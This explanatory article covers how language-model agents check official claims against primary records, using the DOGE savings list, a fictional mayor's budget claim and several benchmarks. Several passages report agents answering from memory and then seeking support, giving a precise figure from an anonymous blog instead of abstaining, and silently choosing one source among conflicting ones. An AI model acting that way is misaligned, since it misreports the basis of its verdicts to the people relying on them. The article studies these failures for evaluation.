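# Evaluating language model agents that check official claims against primary records

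## What it means to check an official claim against the records

Governments, companies and other institutions make public statements about their own conduct, such as how much a city spent on its roads, how many contracts an agency cancelled, or how fast a firm's revenue grew. They also keep budgets, ledgers, contracts, filings and registries, which outsiders can often use to check whether a statement is true. Auditors, journalists and legislative staff have long done this by hand. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) reports that checking a single claim can take up to several hours or days. Researchers now also give the task to agents, which are language models that work in steps and use tools such as search, file reading and database queries.

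### Claims, records and press coverage

An *official claim* is a factual statement that an institution or its representative makes in public, for instance in a speech, press release or annual report. Under one test that Guo and colleagues describe, a statement counts as factual if readily available evidence could settle it, which rules out opinions and private experiences. *Automated Fact Checking* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2018) lists four kinds of factual claim: numerical claims, claims about the properties of people and events, claims about who supported which policy, and claims about who said what. Statements about public money are mostly numerical.

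A *primary record* is a document or dataset that someone made in the course of the activity it documents. The idea comes from archival science. The entry *record* in the InterPARES Trust's terminology database for archivists defines a record as an instrument or by-product of a practical activity, set aside for action or reference. A purchase order is an instrument of buying asphalt, and the ledger entry for the payment is a by-product. Neither exists mainly to persuade the public, which is a major reason to prefer them to an announcement. The University of Arizona Libraries' *Archival research terms glossary* defines a *secondary source* as one that relies on other sources, which includes most press coverage of a budget.

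A case from February 2025 shows why the distinction matters, and why finding a primary record does not settle a claim. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a US federal cost-cutting initiative, published a list of cancelled contracts with about $16 billion in itemised savings. Almost half came from one contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which DOGE entered at $8 billion. A recent version of that contract in a federal database had a value of $8 million, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DOGE claimed it saved $8 billion in one contract* (2025). A CNN report carried by KION traced the larger figure to the original 2022 entry in the procurement database, which the contractor described as a mistake. A checker who stopped at that entry would have confirmed a figure a thousand times too large. The $8 million was itself only a ceiling, and ICE had already used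 the agreement for $3.5 million of work. That left at most $4.5 million to save, as NPR calculated in MPR News' *DOGE released data about federal contract savings. It doesn't add up* (2025).

Eighteen months later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the same website. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) reports that the site overstated savings from ended property leases alone by more than $80 million. ABC News' *DOGE overstated savings on federal 'receipts' website, auditors find* (2026) is a secondary source on those savings. Strictly, the audit is too, because GAO worked from other agencies' data. But whether a document is primary depends on the question, and the audit report is the primary record of what GAO concluded.

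Professional standards favour evidence close to the activity. *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, from the International Fact-Checking Network, requires members to use the best available primary sources and to explain any use of a secondary one. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, ranks original documents above copies, and evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company alone. Because company data is not independent, the standard has auditors test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over it, before relying on it. Official records raise the same problem, since a city's ledger is a primary source but the city keeps it. An agent that only compares a claim with the institution's own books can catch a spokesperson who contradicts them, but not errors that run consistently through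 the books.

Official claims also rarely name or link to the records behind them. In *Intelligent transparency* (2025), the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation reviewed all 80 press releases that ministerial departments and devolved governments published in one week of July 2025. Of the 209 statistical statements in them, 36 (17%) named a source and 18 (9%) linked directly to it. The regulator described the exercise as illustrative and warned that a missing citation does not mean that the analysis is missing. Without a citation, though, a checker has to search for the source.

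### The steps of a check

The following example is invented. A mayor announces that the city "raised road repair spending 20%, to $48 million". The city's records hold two series of figures:

| Road repair, $ million | Last year | This year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved budget | 40 | 48 | +20% |
| Actual spending | 37 | 36 | −2.7% |

The checker has to establish what entity, measure, period, unit and scope a number in a claim refers to. Together these are the number's *binding*. Here the measure is in doubt, because "spending" ordinarily means money paid out, but officials also use the word for money that a council has authorised. The checker also has to know which fiscal years the mayor meant and whether "road repair" includes bridges.

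The records a checker needs to find depend on how the claim is read. If it is about budgets, the checker needs the adopted budgets of both years. If it is about spending, the checker needs the year-end accounts or the ledger. Ten newspaper articles that repeat the mayor's 20% may help to locate these documents, but they add no independent evidence. Under the PCAOB's standard, more evidence of the same type cannot compensate for its poor quality. Such articles can still bias a checker's verdict toward the announcement.

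The checker then computes the percentage changes. The budget changed by (48 − 40) / 40 = 20%, and actual spending changed by (36 − 37) / 37 = −2.7%. The arithmetic is simple, but it is easy to choose the wrong inputs. A checker who compared this year's budget with last year's actual spending would get a rise of 29.7%, which is neither the change in the budget nor the change in actual spending.

Checking a claim includes weighing conflicts between sources. For this year, the budget and the ledger differ by $12 million. Both may be correct, because the budget authorises payments and the ledger lists them. *Reconciliation* means comparing the claim with the records and explaining any difference. A full reconciliation would establish why a quarter of the money stayed unspent, perhaps because contractors started late. Other conflicts are between versions of one record, as with the ICE contract.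 When sources disagree, the PCAOB requires the auditor to perform any further procedures needed to resolve the matter.

The mayor's claim is true only if "spending" means the amount budgeted. In the ordinary sense of the word, the records contradict the claim, because payments fell by 2.7% to $36 million.

**Report.** A one-word verdict would hide the fact that both of the mayor's numbers match the budget exactly. Under the IFCN code, fact-checkers are expected to give the evidence on each side of a claim and enough detail about their sources for readers to repeat the work. Here, that means giving both series, where each figure appears in the city's documents, the calculation, and the definition of "spending" used. Guo and colleagues consider a list of retrieved documents alone a weak justification because it omits the reasoning and assumptions that connect the evidence to the verdict.

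### Three verdicts and four measures

A check ends in one of three verdicts. *Supported* means the records agree with the claim under its stated reading. *Contradicted* means the records are incompatible with it. *Not enough information* means the available records do not settle the matter, for example if the city had not yet closed its accounts for the year. Returning this verdict is called *abstention*.

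All three describe a relation between a claim and a body of evidence. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because automated systems often do not assess the evidence itself. The ICE contract shows why this matters, since the 2022 database entry supported an $8 billion value that was false. Deciding when to abstain also takes discipline. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced an influential dataset built from Wikipedia, and its annotators had to judge claims such as "Shakira is Canadian". The guidelines recommended "not enough information" even when a sentence described the singer as Colombian, because a person can hold two citizenships.

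Sentences with several parts need a further rule. *DeepFact* (2026), a benchmark for checking AI-written research reports, uses nearly the same three labels and applies a strict rule, under which a sentence is labelled contradictory or inconclusive if any part of it is. Fact-checking organisations such as PolitiFact instead grade statements on a scale with steps like "half true", which can accommodate the mayor's claim because it is right about one thing and wrong about another. But Thorne and Vlachos note that the reasoning behind such grades is complex and sometimes inconsistent. A checker using only three verdicts has to put the nuance in the written explanation.

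An evaluator scores an agent by comparing its verdicts with known answers. Suppose, again as an invented case, that an agent checks 1,000 claims of which 100 are false, so the *base rate* of false claims is 10%. The agent returns "contradicted" for 80 of the false claims and 45 of the 900 correct ones.

- *Recall* is the share of false claims that the agent catches: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct claims that it wrongly flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
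- *Precision* is the share of its flags that are right: 80 of 125, or 64%.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If only 20 of the 1,000 claims were false, the same agent would catch 16 of them and wrongly flag 49 of the 980 correct ones. Its precision would drop to about 25%, even though the agent had become no worse. Abstention also affects the results. An agent that answers "not enough information" to every claim never raises a false alarm, but its recall is zero.

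The same measures apply to the search for evidence, where humans also fall short. Thorne and colleagues compared their regular annotators with experts who searched all of Wikipedia without a suggested time limit. The sentences the annotators chose had a precision of 95% and a recall of 72%, meaning that nearly all were relevant but the annotators missed more than a quarter of what the experts found. Most of the low recall scores came from easy claims with dozens of interchangeable supporting sentences, so the omissions mattered less than the 72% figure implies. Omissions can matter more in an audit, where one missing contract amendment can reverse the verdict.

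### From labelled statements to agents that query data

Early datasets left out most of these steps. In 2014 Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel released 221 fact-checked political claims with links to the spreadsheets, statistical tables and PDF reports that journalists had used. The evidence was realistic, but the collection was too small and its formats too varied for the machine learning of the time, as Thorne and Vlachos explain. Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, built a larger dataset, LIAR, by leaving out the evidence. It has 12,836 statements with PolitiFact's ratings on six levels. Wang's models predicted the rating from the wording and from facts about the speaker, such as party and past ratings, without checking the statement against any records. The best model was right 27% of the time, against 21% for always guessing the most common label.

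FEVER restored evidence to the task in 2018. Annotators wrote its 185,445 claims by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia, and a system had to find the sentences that supported or refuted each claim. A correct label with the wrong evidence counted as an error. This rule brought the task much closer to auditing, where a conclusion needs a documented basis. It also lowered scores. The best baseline system reached 51% on labels alone and 32% when the evidence also had to be correct. Wikipedia is a secondary source, and 87% of the claims needed only one of its pages, a limitation noted in *CFEVER* (2024), which introduced a Chinese dataset modeled on FEVER.

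Later datasets used other kinds of evidence. TabFact (2020) required sums, averages and comparisons over tables, FEVEROUS (2021) combined Wikipedia's text with its tables, and by 2024 researchers were using financial reports, which auditors handle in practice. In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared company statements with the underlying transactions. Because real ledgers are confidential, they had GPT-4 generate the transactions and insert errors into 371 real statements. In tests on samples from this set, GPT-4 recognised every correct statement and every statement with a single error. But it completed all five stages, from detecting an error through citing the accounting standard to correcting the table, in only 4% of the single-error cases. The scores are weak evidence about current agents, because GPT-4 is long out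 of date and the errors were artificial, but the gap between detecting an error and completing the audit is a more useful result.

The datasets of 2026 are designed for agents that do their own calculations. *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) uses databases too large for a model to read, so the model has to query them. *FinVerify* (November 2026) checks an agent's answer to a financial question, the program that computed it and the citations behind it against the evidence, much as a senior auditor checks a junior's working papers. The check includes any date as of which the figures must hold.

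## Turning a statement into a question the records can answer

Officials often make several claims at once, and a single verdict on the whole statement can't show which are true. In its entry for the ICE contract, DOGE claimed that ICE had an $8 billion agreement with a company called D&G Support Services, that the government had cancelled it, and that cancelling it saved $8 billion. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald reported that the federal procurement database showed a termination in late January 2025, so the second claim is correct, but the other two are wrong.

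### Splitting a statement into claims

Researchers call this splitting *decomposition*. They usually pair it with *decontextualization*, rewriting each part so that a reader can understand it alone. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) describes the two as complementary, because one divides a sentence and the other adds information to the pieces. For example, "Cancelling it saved $8 billion" is useless as a search query until "it" is replaced with the agreement's name. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a model selects the checkable content of a sentence, supplies missing context, identifies how the parts relate, and then writes out separate claims. The model can also stop early and return "No verifiable claim".

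The relation between the parts of a claim needs its own check, because the error may be there. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives an example from a dataset of scientific claims, which says that a gene variant has two effects on brain proteins, causing certain neurons to degenerate. The claim was rated as supported when checked as a whole, because two of its three parts were right, but the causal part was rated as refuted when each part was checked separately. A minister who announces that the department reduced accidents by hiring 500 inspectors is making the same kind of claim.

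Splitting a claim into parts does not always help. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts and had annotators mark the passages in news articles that bore on each part. About 20% of the rumours were false, but only 8% of the parts were, so a checker sees mostly true statements after splitting. When each part came with its own passages, a language model judged the full claims better than it did without splitting. When each part came with the same full set of articles, splitting did not improve the results and often made them worse.

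The successful setup made the task easier by giving the model passages chosen by people and the correct label for each part. In a further test with predicted labels, wrong labels on the parts harmed the final verdict more than abstentions did. An agent that checks official claims should therefore search separately for each part and leave a part undecided when its evidence is missing.

### Binding each number

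Each part then needs its binding. For the claim that cancelling the ICE agreement saved $8 billion, the bindings are as follows.

| Binding | What the checker must settle | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Which agreement? | ICE's purchase agreement with D&G Support Services |
| Measure | What counts as savings? | The agreement's maximum value minus the work already ordered |
| Period | Over which dates? | September 2022 to an apparent expiry in 2027 |
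| Unit | Billions or millions? | Millions of dollars |
| Scope | Which costs does the figure leave out? | Anything still owed to the contractor on termination |

Roughly comparing amounts can catch a wrong unit. Axios' *The math questions behind DOGE's $55 billion savings claim* (2025) notes that ICE's annual budget was about $9 billion. A support contract for its diversity office could hardly have used most of that.

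A wrong measure is harder to notice. After DOGE corrected the entry, its site listed the agreement's $8 million maximum as savings, although the orders already placed left at most $4.5 million to save. An agent that looked up the agreement would find the same $8 million maximum in the database and could return "supported" with high confidence because the figures match.

### Terms that separate a claim from the record

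A legislature *budgets* public money when it gives an agency permission to use it. The agency *obligates* the money when it makes a legal commitment, such as by placing an order, and *spends* it when it pays. The amounts at each stage can differ greatly. On September 30, 2025, the US government had $2.122 trillion in orders for goods and services that it had neither received nor paid for in advance, according to the Treasury Department (2026). That equals about 30% of federal spending in the fiscal year that ended that day, which The Daily Beast's *Musk's DOGE Chainsaw Massacre Ended With Higher Spending* (2025) gives as $7.01 trillion.

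A contract's *ceiling* is the most that the government may buy under it. It can include options, which are extensions that the government may take up or decline. The amount committed is only what the agency has obligated so far. MPR News compares the ceiling of purchase agreements like ICE's to a large line of credit. ICE's agreement has an $8 million ceiling and $3.5 million in orders, and the Hawaii Tribune-Herald reported $2.5 million as spent. Any of these three figures could be taken for the size of the contract. Neither outlet explains the $1 million difference between orders and spending, but unpaid orders would produce such a gap.

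Savings can also be *gross*, counting only the reduction, or *net*, subtracting the costs that come with it. The Air Force cut the ceiling of a $43.5 million financial management contract by more than $28 million, and DOGE listed that amount as savings. According to GAO, the Air Force then extended the contract by six months and gave the same contractor a new $27.4 million contract for the same work. The new contract alone cancels out nearly all of the gross savings. Terminating a contract also costs money, since the government has to settle with the contractor for work done and expenses incurred.

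A *multi-year total* sounds larger than a yearly amount. DOGE listed $4 billion in savings on a ten-year Air Force programme to modernise computer networks at its bases. Spread evenly, that would be $400 million a year, so comparing the full $4 billion with one year's budget would overstate the savings' share of that budget tenfold.

A change can also be measured in *nominal* dollars, which are the dollars of each year, or in *inflation-adjusted* dollars, which remove the effect of rising prices. It can be measured from last year or from a *forecast* of what would have happened otherwise. Federal spending was $6.95 trillion in fiscal 2024 and $7.01 trillion in fiscal 2025. In the table below, the 3% inflation rate and the $7.2 trillion forecast are invented.

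| Fiscal 2025 spending compared with | Change |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, nominal | +0.9% |
| Fiscal 2024, adjusted for 3% inflation | −2.1% |
| A forecast of $7.2 trillion | −2.6% |

An official could use the same accounts to announce a cut or a rise, depending on the comparison. The checker has to find out which comparison the official meant or, if the statement doesn't make this clear, report the result under each plausible reading.

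### The savings list of 2025

DOGE began posting its list, which it called the Wall of Receipts, on February 17, 2025, and announced $55 billion in total savings on the site. An NPR analysis carried by MPR News compared the listed contracts with federal spending data, and the total shrank at each step of the analysis.

| DOGE's savings in February 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Total announced on the site | 55 |
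| Itemised contracts, as first posted | 16 |
| Itemised contracts after the ICE correction | 8.5 |
| Contracts that NPR found to be cancelled | about 2 |

To get the last figure, reporters searched for each entry's award number among more than 130,000 contracts that agencies had modified since January 20. Just over half of the listed contracts, with $6.5 billion in claimed savings, had not been terminated. One of them, a billion-dollar computer support contract at the Social Security Administration, had gained $1.8 million in obligations.

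Contract ceilings inflated the list's total further. KION reported that the three largest entries after ICE's were US Agency for International Development (USAID) contracts, each with a ceiling of $655 million. Axios noted that DOGE seemed to count the face value of multiyear contracts, including money that agencies might already have spent.

DOGE's site listed $8 billion for the ICE entry, next to a screenshot that showed $8 million, although the database had shown the corrected value since January 22, 2025. On February 18 DOGE removed the screenshot and linked to the outdated $8 billion version. The next morning it changed the savings to $8 million but kept the outdated link. In a post on X, DOGE called the original figure a typo and wrote that it "has always used the correct $8M in its calculations".

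The itemised list contradicts that reply, because its total fell by almost $8 billion after the correction. The $55 billion headline figure did not change, which would fit DOGE's account if the figure had never included the error. But $46.5 billion of it had no itemised source, so outsiders could not check whether it had. Spokespeople for DOGE and the White House did not answer NPR's requests for clarification.

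Fortune (2025) reported that in early March DOGE removed more than 1,000 contracts from the list without an announcement, lowering the claimed savings by $4 billion. But the list kept growing. A copy of DOGE's *Estimated Savings* (2025) from late July has a headline total of $199 billion, with about $53 billion itemised for contracts, $44 billion for grants and $140 million for leases. The page describes these items as roughly 30% of the total, although they add up to 49%. It also gives savings per taxpayer to the cent, as $1,236.02, although the total used to calculate that figure is rounded to the nearest billion.

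The same page defines savings as a contract's total value, including options, minus the amount currently obligated. This formula counts any money the government might have spent but had not yet committed as saved. GAO, by contrast, counts a *deobligation*, in which an agency withdraws money already committed to a contract, as a saving because the agency may be able to use the money for something else. It calls a lower contract ceiling only potential "cost avoidance", since the agency can raise the ceiling again or buy the same work through another contract.

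By July 2026 the list contained 13,476 contracts, all marked as terminated, with $61.0 billion in claimed savings. GAO's auditors compared them with the procurement database as it stood in April 2026.

| Status in the procurement database | Claimed savings, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Terminated, at least in part | 26.4 |
| No termination | 27.4 |
| Not identifiable from DOGE's data | 7.2 |

DOGE warned on its page that termination notices could take up to a month to appear in the database, and said that its own figures came directly from agency officials. The delay might explain part of what NPR found in February 2025, but not much of GAO's result, because the last terminations on the list date from October 2025, six months before the comparison. Missing updates may matter more. State Department officials told the auditors that staff cuts at USAID had left several thousand terminated contracts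 without an update in the database, so GAO concluded that its figure for contracts without a recorded termination may be slightly too high.

DOGE's formula reproduced only $16.8 billion of the claimed savings. Another $12.7 billion matched a cut in the ceiling or a deobligation, and the auditors could not determine how DOGE calculated $24.3 billion. They also examined 21 contracts at the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in detail and found $77.8 million in deobligations. DOGE had claimed more than $5.7 billion on just two of the 21. It had claimed $14.7 million on a smaller HHS contract, although the work continued to its planned end and the agency recovered $141,489. The sample was too small to represent the whole list. DOGE also understated savings in the sample, claiming nothing for a COVID-19 testing contract from which HHS had withdrawn about $50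 million.

DOGE did not answer the auditors' questions or comment on their draft. Its formal mission ended on July 4, 2026, and the White House does not plan a final report on its performance, according to MeriTalk.

### False, misleading or beyond the records

The savings list has several kinds of problem. Some entries are false under any reasonable meaning of "savings". DOGE claimed $1.7 billion in savings on a contract for computer support at more than 700 military medical facilities. It had marked the contract for termination but agreed to leave it alone after meeting with defence officials. GAO found that the Defense Department had not ended the contract, narrowed it or withdrawn money from it.

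Other claims are literally accurate but lead readers to a false conclusion. DOGE listed 264 property leases for termination, but 108 of them, worth $15.3 million, were already set to end before DOGE existed. It would be true to say that the government was ending those 108 leases, but a reader who found them on DOGE's website would reasonably, and wrongly, conclude that DOGE was responsible. Similarly, the mayor's claim that road repair "spending" rose 20% is true of the amount budgeted but not of the amount paid out.

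One way to handle such claims is to write down the implied claim and check it separately. Fact-checkers do this by experience, but it is hard to automate. Akhter and colleagues describe an earlier dataset, ClaimDecomp, that includes both literal and implied claims. The implied claims come from explanations that journalists had already written. An agent given only the statement has no such explanation, and it may infer an implication the speaker never intended. The safest practice is to give separate verdicts on the literal and implied claims and print the wording of both, so that a reader can reject the implication.

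Some questions, such as those about the future, can't be answered from any record. The Air Force lowered the ceiling of its network programme by $3.75 billion, but an official told GAO that the Air Force could raise it again and probably would if the need arose. The records confirm the reduction, but whether the Air Force will save the money depends on what it buys over the coming years.

Claims about causes raise a different problem, because they depend on what would have happened otherwise. Federal spending rose by $60 billion in fiscal 2025, but this does not prove that DOGE saved nothing, since spending might have risen more without it. That fiscal year also began more than three months before DOGE existed. Records can rule out some causes, as the dates of the 108 leases do, but budget tables alone rarely show what the cause was.

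Records cannot settle value judgments. A contract shows what ICE's diversity office was buying and at what price, but whether the purchase was wasteful depends on what a government ought to pay for.

"Not enough information" is a poor verdict for a value judgment because it implies that another document could settle the matter. It fits the $7.2 billion in contracts that GAO could not identify, because DOGE could help settle that question by publishing the contract numbers. An agent therefore needs to be able to mark a claim as uncheckable before it starts searching, and to say which related factual question, if any, it answered instead.

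### Can models tell which claims are checkable?

An agent that sorts claims in this way has to recognise which ones a record can settle. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested a closely related ability, using rules instead of public statements. Companies increasingly use software to check whether an AI agent's actions comply with regulations. A few lines of code can check some regulatory conditions, such as whether a firm kept its logs for 24 months, but others, such as whether a disclosure is "adequate", need judgment. Rhodes asked four models, Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, to sort 832 conditions into these two groups. The models produced about 22,000 labels across variations in the instructions and wording.

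Rhodes measured agreement between models with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was between 0.92 and 0.99 on clear cases, but fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on 231 conditions drawn from the EU AI Act and from guidance by FINRA, a US financial regulator. The models also erred in different directions. Llama classified 37% of the conditions that needed judgment as checkable by code, while GPT-4o sent 74% of the checkable ones to a judge.

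On 73 rules from a working credit agent, all four models tended to treat judgments as checkable. GPT-4o, which had been the most cautious on regulations, did so for 71% of the conditions that needed judgment. Rhodes attributes this to wording that looks mechanical. For example, one rule forbids the agent to set a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. The field's name makes the rule look checkable by a simple lookup, but the agent fills in the field itself, so the lookup would only repeat the agent's own account. A model could easily make the same mistake with a column headed "savings" on an institution's website.

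More detailed instructions made the models agree more often, but not reliably on the right answer. Adding a decision procedure and worked examples cut the share of disputed conditions by 31 percentage points on the EU AI Act. Across both regulatory sources, the models became unanimous on 71 conditions they had previously disputed, and were right on 58% of them. A majority vote had previously been right on 49% of the same conditions, but labelling them all "checkable" would have been right on 75%.

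These results suggest a risk in checking official claims but don't reliably measure its size. The models are old by current standards, and another model assigned most of the reference answers for the regulations. Rhodes partly addressed the second weakness by having a person sort 53 FINRA rules without seeing the models' answers. Agreement among the models was again low, with kappa between 0.34 and 0.48, but this time all of them leaned toward caution. The low agreement therefore looks more robust than the direction of the errors. The credit agent's rules included only 24 conditions that needed judgment, so the percentages for those rules are rough. A fifth model, trained to reason before answering, did worse on them and treated 92% of the judgments as checkable, but it was a small model.

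Rhodes's alternative is to have a model write the check as a program and then test the program. It has to read fields that the agent cannot alter, and its result has to change when the relevant facts change but stay the same when the record is only reworded. For a savings claim, this would mean naming the contract and the database fields before deciding that the claim is checkable, and using fields that the claimant did not fill in to support the claim. On the credit agent's rules, 85% of the conditions that passed these tests were truly checkable, compared with 67% of all the conditions. The tests cannot show that a check covers everything a rule requires. For example, one rule imposed three obligations, and its program checked only one.

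## Finding and reading the right records

Once the meaning of a claim is settled, an agent has to find the documents that can confirm or contradict it. It must identify the body that holds the record, search that body's portal, pick the right version, match names across databases, and extract the text. A mistake at any step can lead to a wrong verdict, even if the document the agent finds is genuine.

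### Choosing a source

The institution that makes a claim often does not hold the best record for checking it. DOGE announced the savings from the ICE contract, but the evidence was in the federal procurement database. An agent that searches the wrong institution's website usually finds either nothing or the announcement. If it finds nothing, it may return "not enough information" even though the record is public. A reader can notice this error only if the agent lists the places it searched.

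Agents also need a way to rank the sources they find. *DeepWeb-Bench* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a test of financial research on the open web, sorts them into four levels of provenance.

| Level | Sources |
|---|---|
| T1 | Regulatory filings, regulators' publications, final rules, and press releases whose figures are subject to securities law |
| T2 | Research firms with public methods, and formal statistical datasets |
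| T3 | Reputable media and named analysts at investment banks |
| T4 | Blogs, forums and unverified posts |

The top level contains both a company's annual report and the press release that announces its results. Grouping them together suits a benchmark in which agents look up figures, because the law covers the numbers in both, but it doesn't suit a check of the press release itself. An agent that only prefers top-level sources could find the release, match the figure and return "supported" after comparing the claim with itself. The agent therefore has to note who issued each source and whether that source documents the activity or only repeats the claim.

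Each of the benchmark's 100 tasks is a table of eight companies or similar entities and eight questions. In a task on Chinese electric car makers, the questions range from how many cars each delivered to how much of its earnings an EU tariff puts at risk. One question in each task asks for a published figure, four require calculations, and two involve scenarios or projections. The remaining question tests whether the agent handles conflicting sources or admits that no reliable figure exists. An agent has 30 minutes and 200 tool calls to fill all 64 cells, and can earn partial credit for each.

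Xie and colleagues tested nine models, including several released in early 2026. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 33.4%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 31.8%, and the nine models averaged 27.2%. GPT-5.5 also graded the answers, so its narrow lead is weak evidence that it is the better model. However, its grades agreed well with those of two human graders on a sample of 200 cells.

One cell was meant to hold the profit margin on an AI chip made by Qualcomm, which does not publish that figure. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly answered that it was not available, but Qwen 3.6 Plus gave a precise number from an anonymous blog. An agent that made Qwen's mistake when checking an official claim would give a confident verdict when it should abstain.

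Xie and colleagues conclude that retrieval is not the bottleneck. Two annotators sorted 500 failed cells by cause and attributed only 12% to 14% to a failure to find a public source. But this category leaves out many cases that an auditor would count as failures to establish the right record. Another 14% to 18% of failures came from "silent source choice", which apparently means using one source without mentioning that others disagree, and 12% to 15% came from going outside the scope of the question. Cells that needed only a published figure averaged just 33%, though time pressure may explain part of this, because 30 minutes allows about 28 seconds per cell and an empty cell scores zero.

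Other evidence also suggests that finding the right material matters. Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which 15 models tried to predict PolitiFact's six-level ratings of more than 6,000 claims. The models did poorly even with web search, but did better when the researchers gave them curated evidence.

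### Searching a portal

Greek law requires ministries, municipalities and public agencies to publish their administrative decisions on a national platform called Diavgeia, which holds more than 71 million of them. *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (Antoniou, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) describes each entry as having a PDF, a unique code, and separate fields for the issuing body, signatories, date, status and version. Software can download all of this through a public interface that limits the number of requests.

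This is far more than DOGE's savings list offered, since every decision has an identifier that a reader can look up. But Diavgeia publishes individual decisions, while officials usually talk about totals. In a sample of about a million decisions, mostly from 2021, Aristotle University of Thessaloniki issued 24,997, so a claim about its yearly spending could depend on thousands of them.

Antoniou and colleagues built a system that answers questions about the archive. A keyword search picks the eight best matches, and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, writes an answer from them. Keyword search misses records that use different words, as when a mayor says "road repair" and the ledger lists "pavement rehabilitation". The limit of eight can also make totals too low, because if twelve decisions are relevant, the system can add up at most eight. A result count equal to the search limit is therefore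 a sign that relevant records may be missing.

Searching by meaning instead of keywords could help with the first problem. But many decisions in an archive like this one share the same legal boilerplate, so software may treat two documents about different purchases as similar because they use the same template.

Errors also occur when public bodies share a name. The test set included six decisions from a research centre called Athena. The system found five of them but replaced the sixth with an unrelated decision. The codes of the centre's decisions all contain 469ΗΞΩ, while the wrong decision's code contains 469ΗΡΙ, so comparing the codes could have exposed the mistake. The system still reported the correct sum of €11,170.33, so checking the total would not have revealed the error.

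### Searching or remembering

An agent with a working search tool may still recall an answer from its training data and then look for a page that supports it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports several tests for this behavior. The first uses BrowseComp, a popular set of hard web search questions.

The researchers first took away all tools and gave each model four attempts per question. One model, MiniMax M2.5, got 44.5% of the questions right at least once. In the next test, six models could search a fixed collection of documents, from which the researchers had removed everything that supported the right answer. Their average score fell from 26.1% without tools to 6.2% with the search tool.

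*LiveBrowseComp* treats the fall as a failure because it holds that a good agent should keep a plausible answer when a search finds no support for it. In fact-checking, though, an agent that can't find a record should not report a figure from memory, and the score counts an honest abstention as a miss. The remaining documents also included misleading ones that looked relevant. The fall alone therefore does not show how often the agents were misled and how often they were properly cautious.

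In the search logs, more than half of the agents' queries were based on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. When a search did return supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three steps only 25% to 32% of the time. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) similarly reports that its model tended to rely on internal knowledge instead of searching extensively on open-ended research questions.

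To keep models from answering from memory, the researchers had people write 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. The table gives average scores with search for four of the 11 models tested, all from late 2025 or early 2026.

| Model | BrowseComp | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% |
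| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% |

All 11 models scored lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp, by 14 to 36 points. Human searchers solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions do not seem to be harder. This is good evidence that memory inflates models' scores on older questions. Several models still outscored the people on the new questions, so the drop does not mean that the agents cannot search.

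A city budget adopted last month is probably absent from a model's training data, so the agent has to find it. But for a famous claim from several years ago, the model may have learned more from the press coverage than from the record. An evaluator can look for signs that the agent relied on its training instead of the record by checking its log for figures that appeared in its reasoning before they appeared in any document.

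### Picking the right version

A budget can exist as a draft, an adopted text and a series of amendments, and a company can restate last year's accounts after finding an error. Suppose the invented city's draft budget gave road repair $52 million, the council adopted $48 million, and an amendment later cut this to $45 million. An agent could find any of the three versions on the city's website, but only one matches the mayor's figure.

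These mistakes are hard to notice because the number in the agent's report matches the cited page exactly, as it would have with the 2022 entry for the ICE contract. The best warning sign is a later document with the same title or contract number, so an agent should search for one before relying on the one it found.

To judge whether the mayor spoke accurately, the checker needs the version of the record in force on the day of the speech, which may not be the newest. If a later amendment changes the figure, the checker should note this separately, since the mayor could not have cited an amendment that did not yet exist. But a correction that already existed when the official spoke, as in the ICE case, counts against the claim.

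Diavgeia's status field marks each decision as published, pending revocation or revoked, and other fields give the version number and the time of the last change. An agent that downloads only the PDF misses this information and could cite a revoked decision as if it were still in force.

### Matching names across registries

Companies often hold government contracts under names that do not resemble their owners' names. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026) gives the example of Blue Aerospace LLC, which belongs to HEICO Corp. Suppose an official says the US government signed $10 million in contracts with HEICO's companies last year. The amounts in this example are invented, but the databases and the ownership link are real.

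1. The checker searches the contract database for contractors with "HEICO" in their name and finds $6 million. At this point the claim looks false.
2. The database also has a field for each contractor's ultimate parent company. Filtering that field by HEICO's identifier adds $4 million in contracts with Blue Aerospace.
3. Contractors fill in that field themselves, so the checker looks for confirmation in the list of subsidiaries that HEICO files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The two sources share no common identifier, so the checker has to match the full legal names.
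4. The checker confirms that HEICO owned Blue Aerospace when the government signed the contracts.

The records now support the claim. An agent that stopped after the first step would have wrongly returned "contradicted", and its search results would have contained no sign that $4 million was missing.

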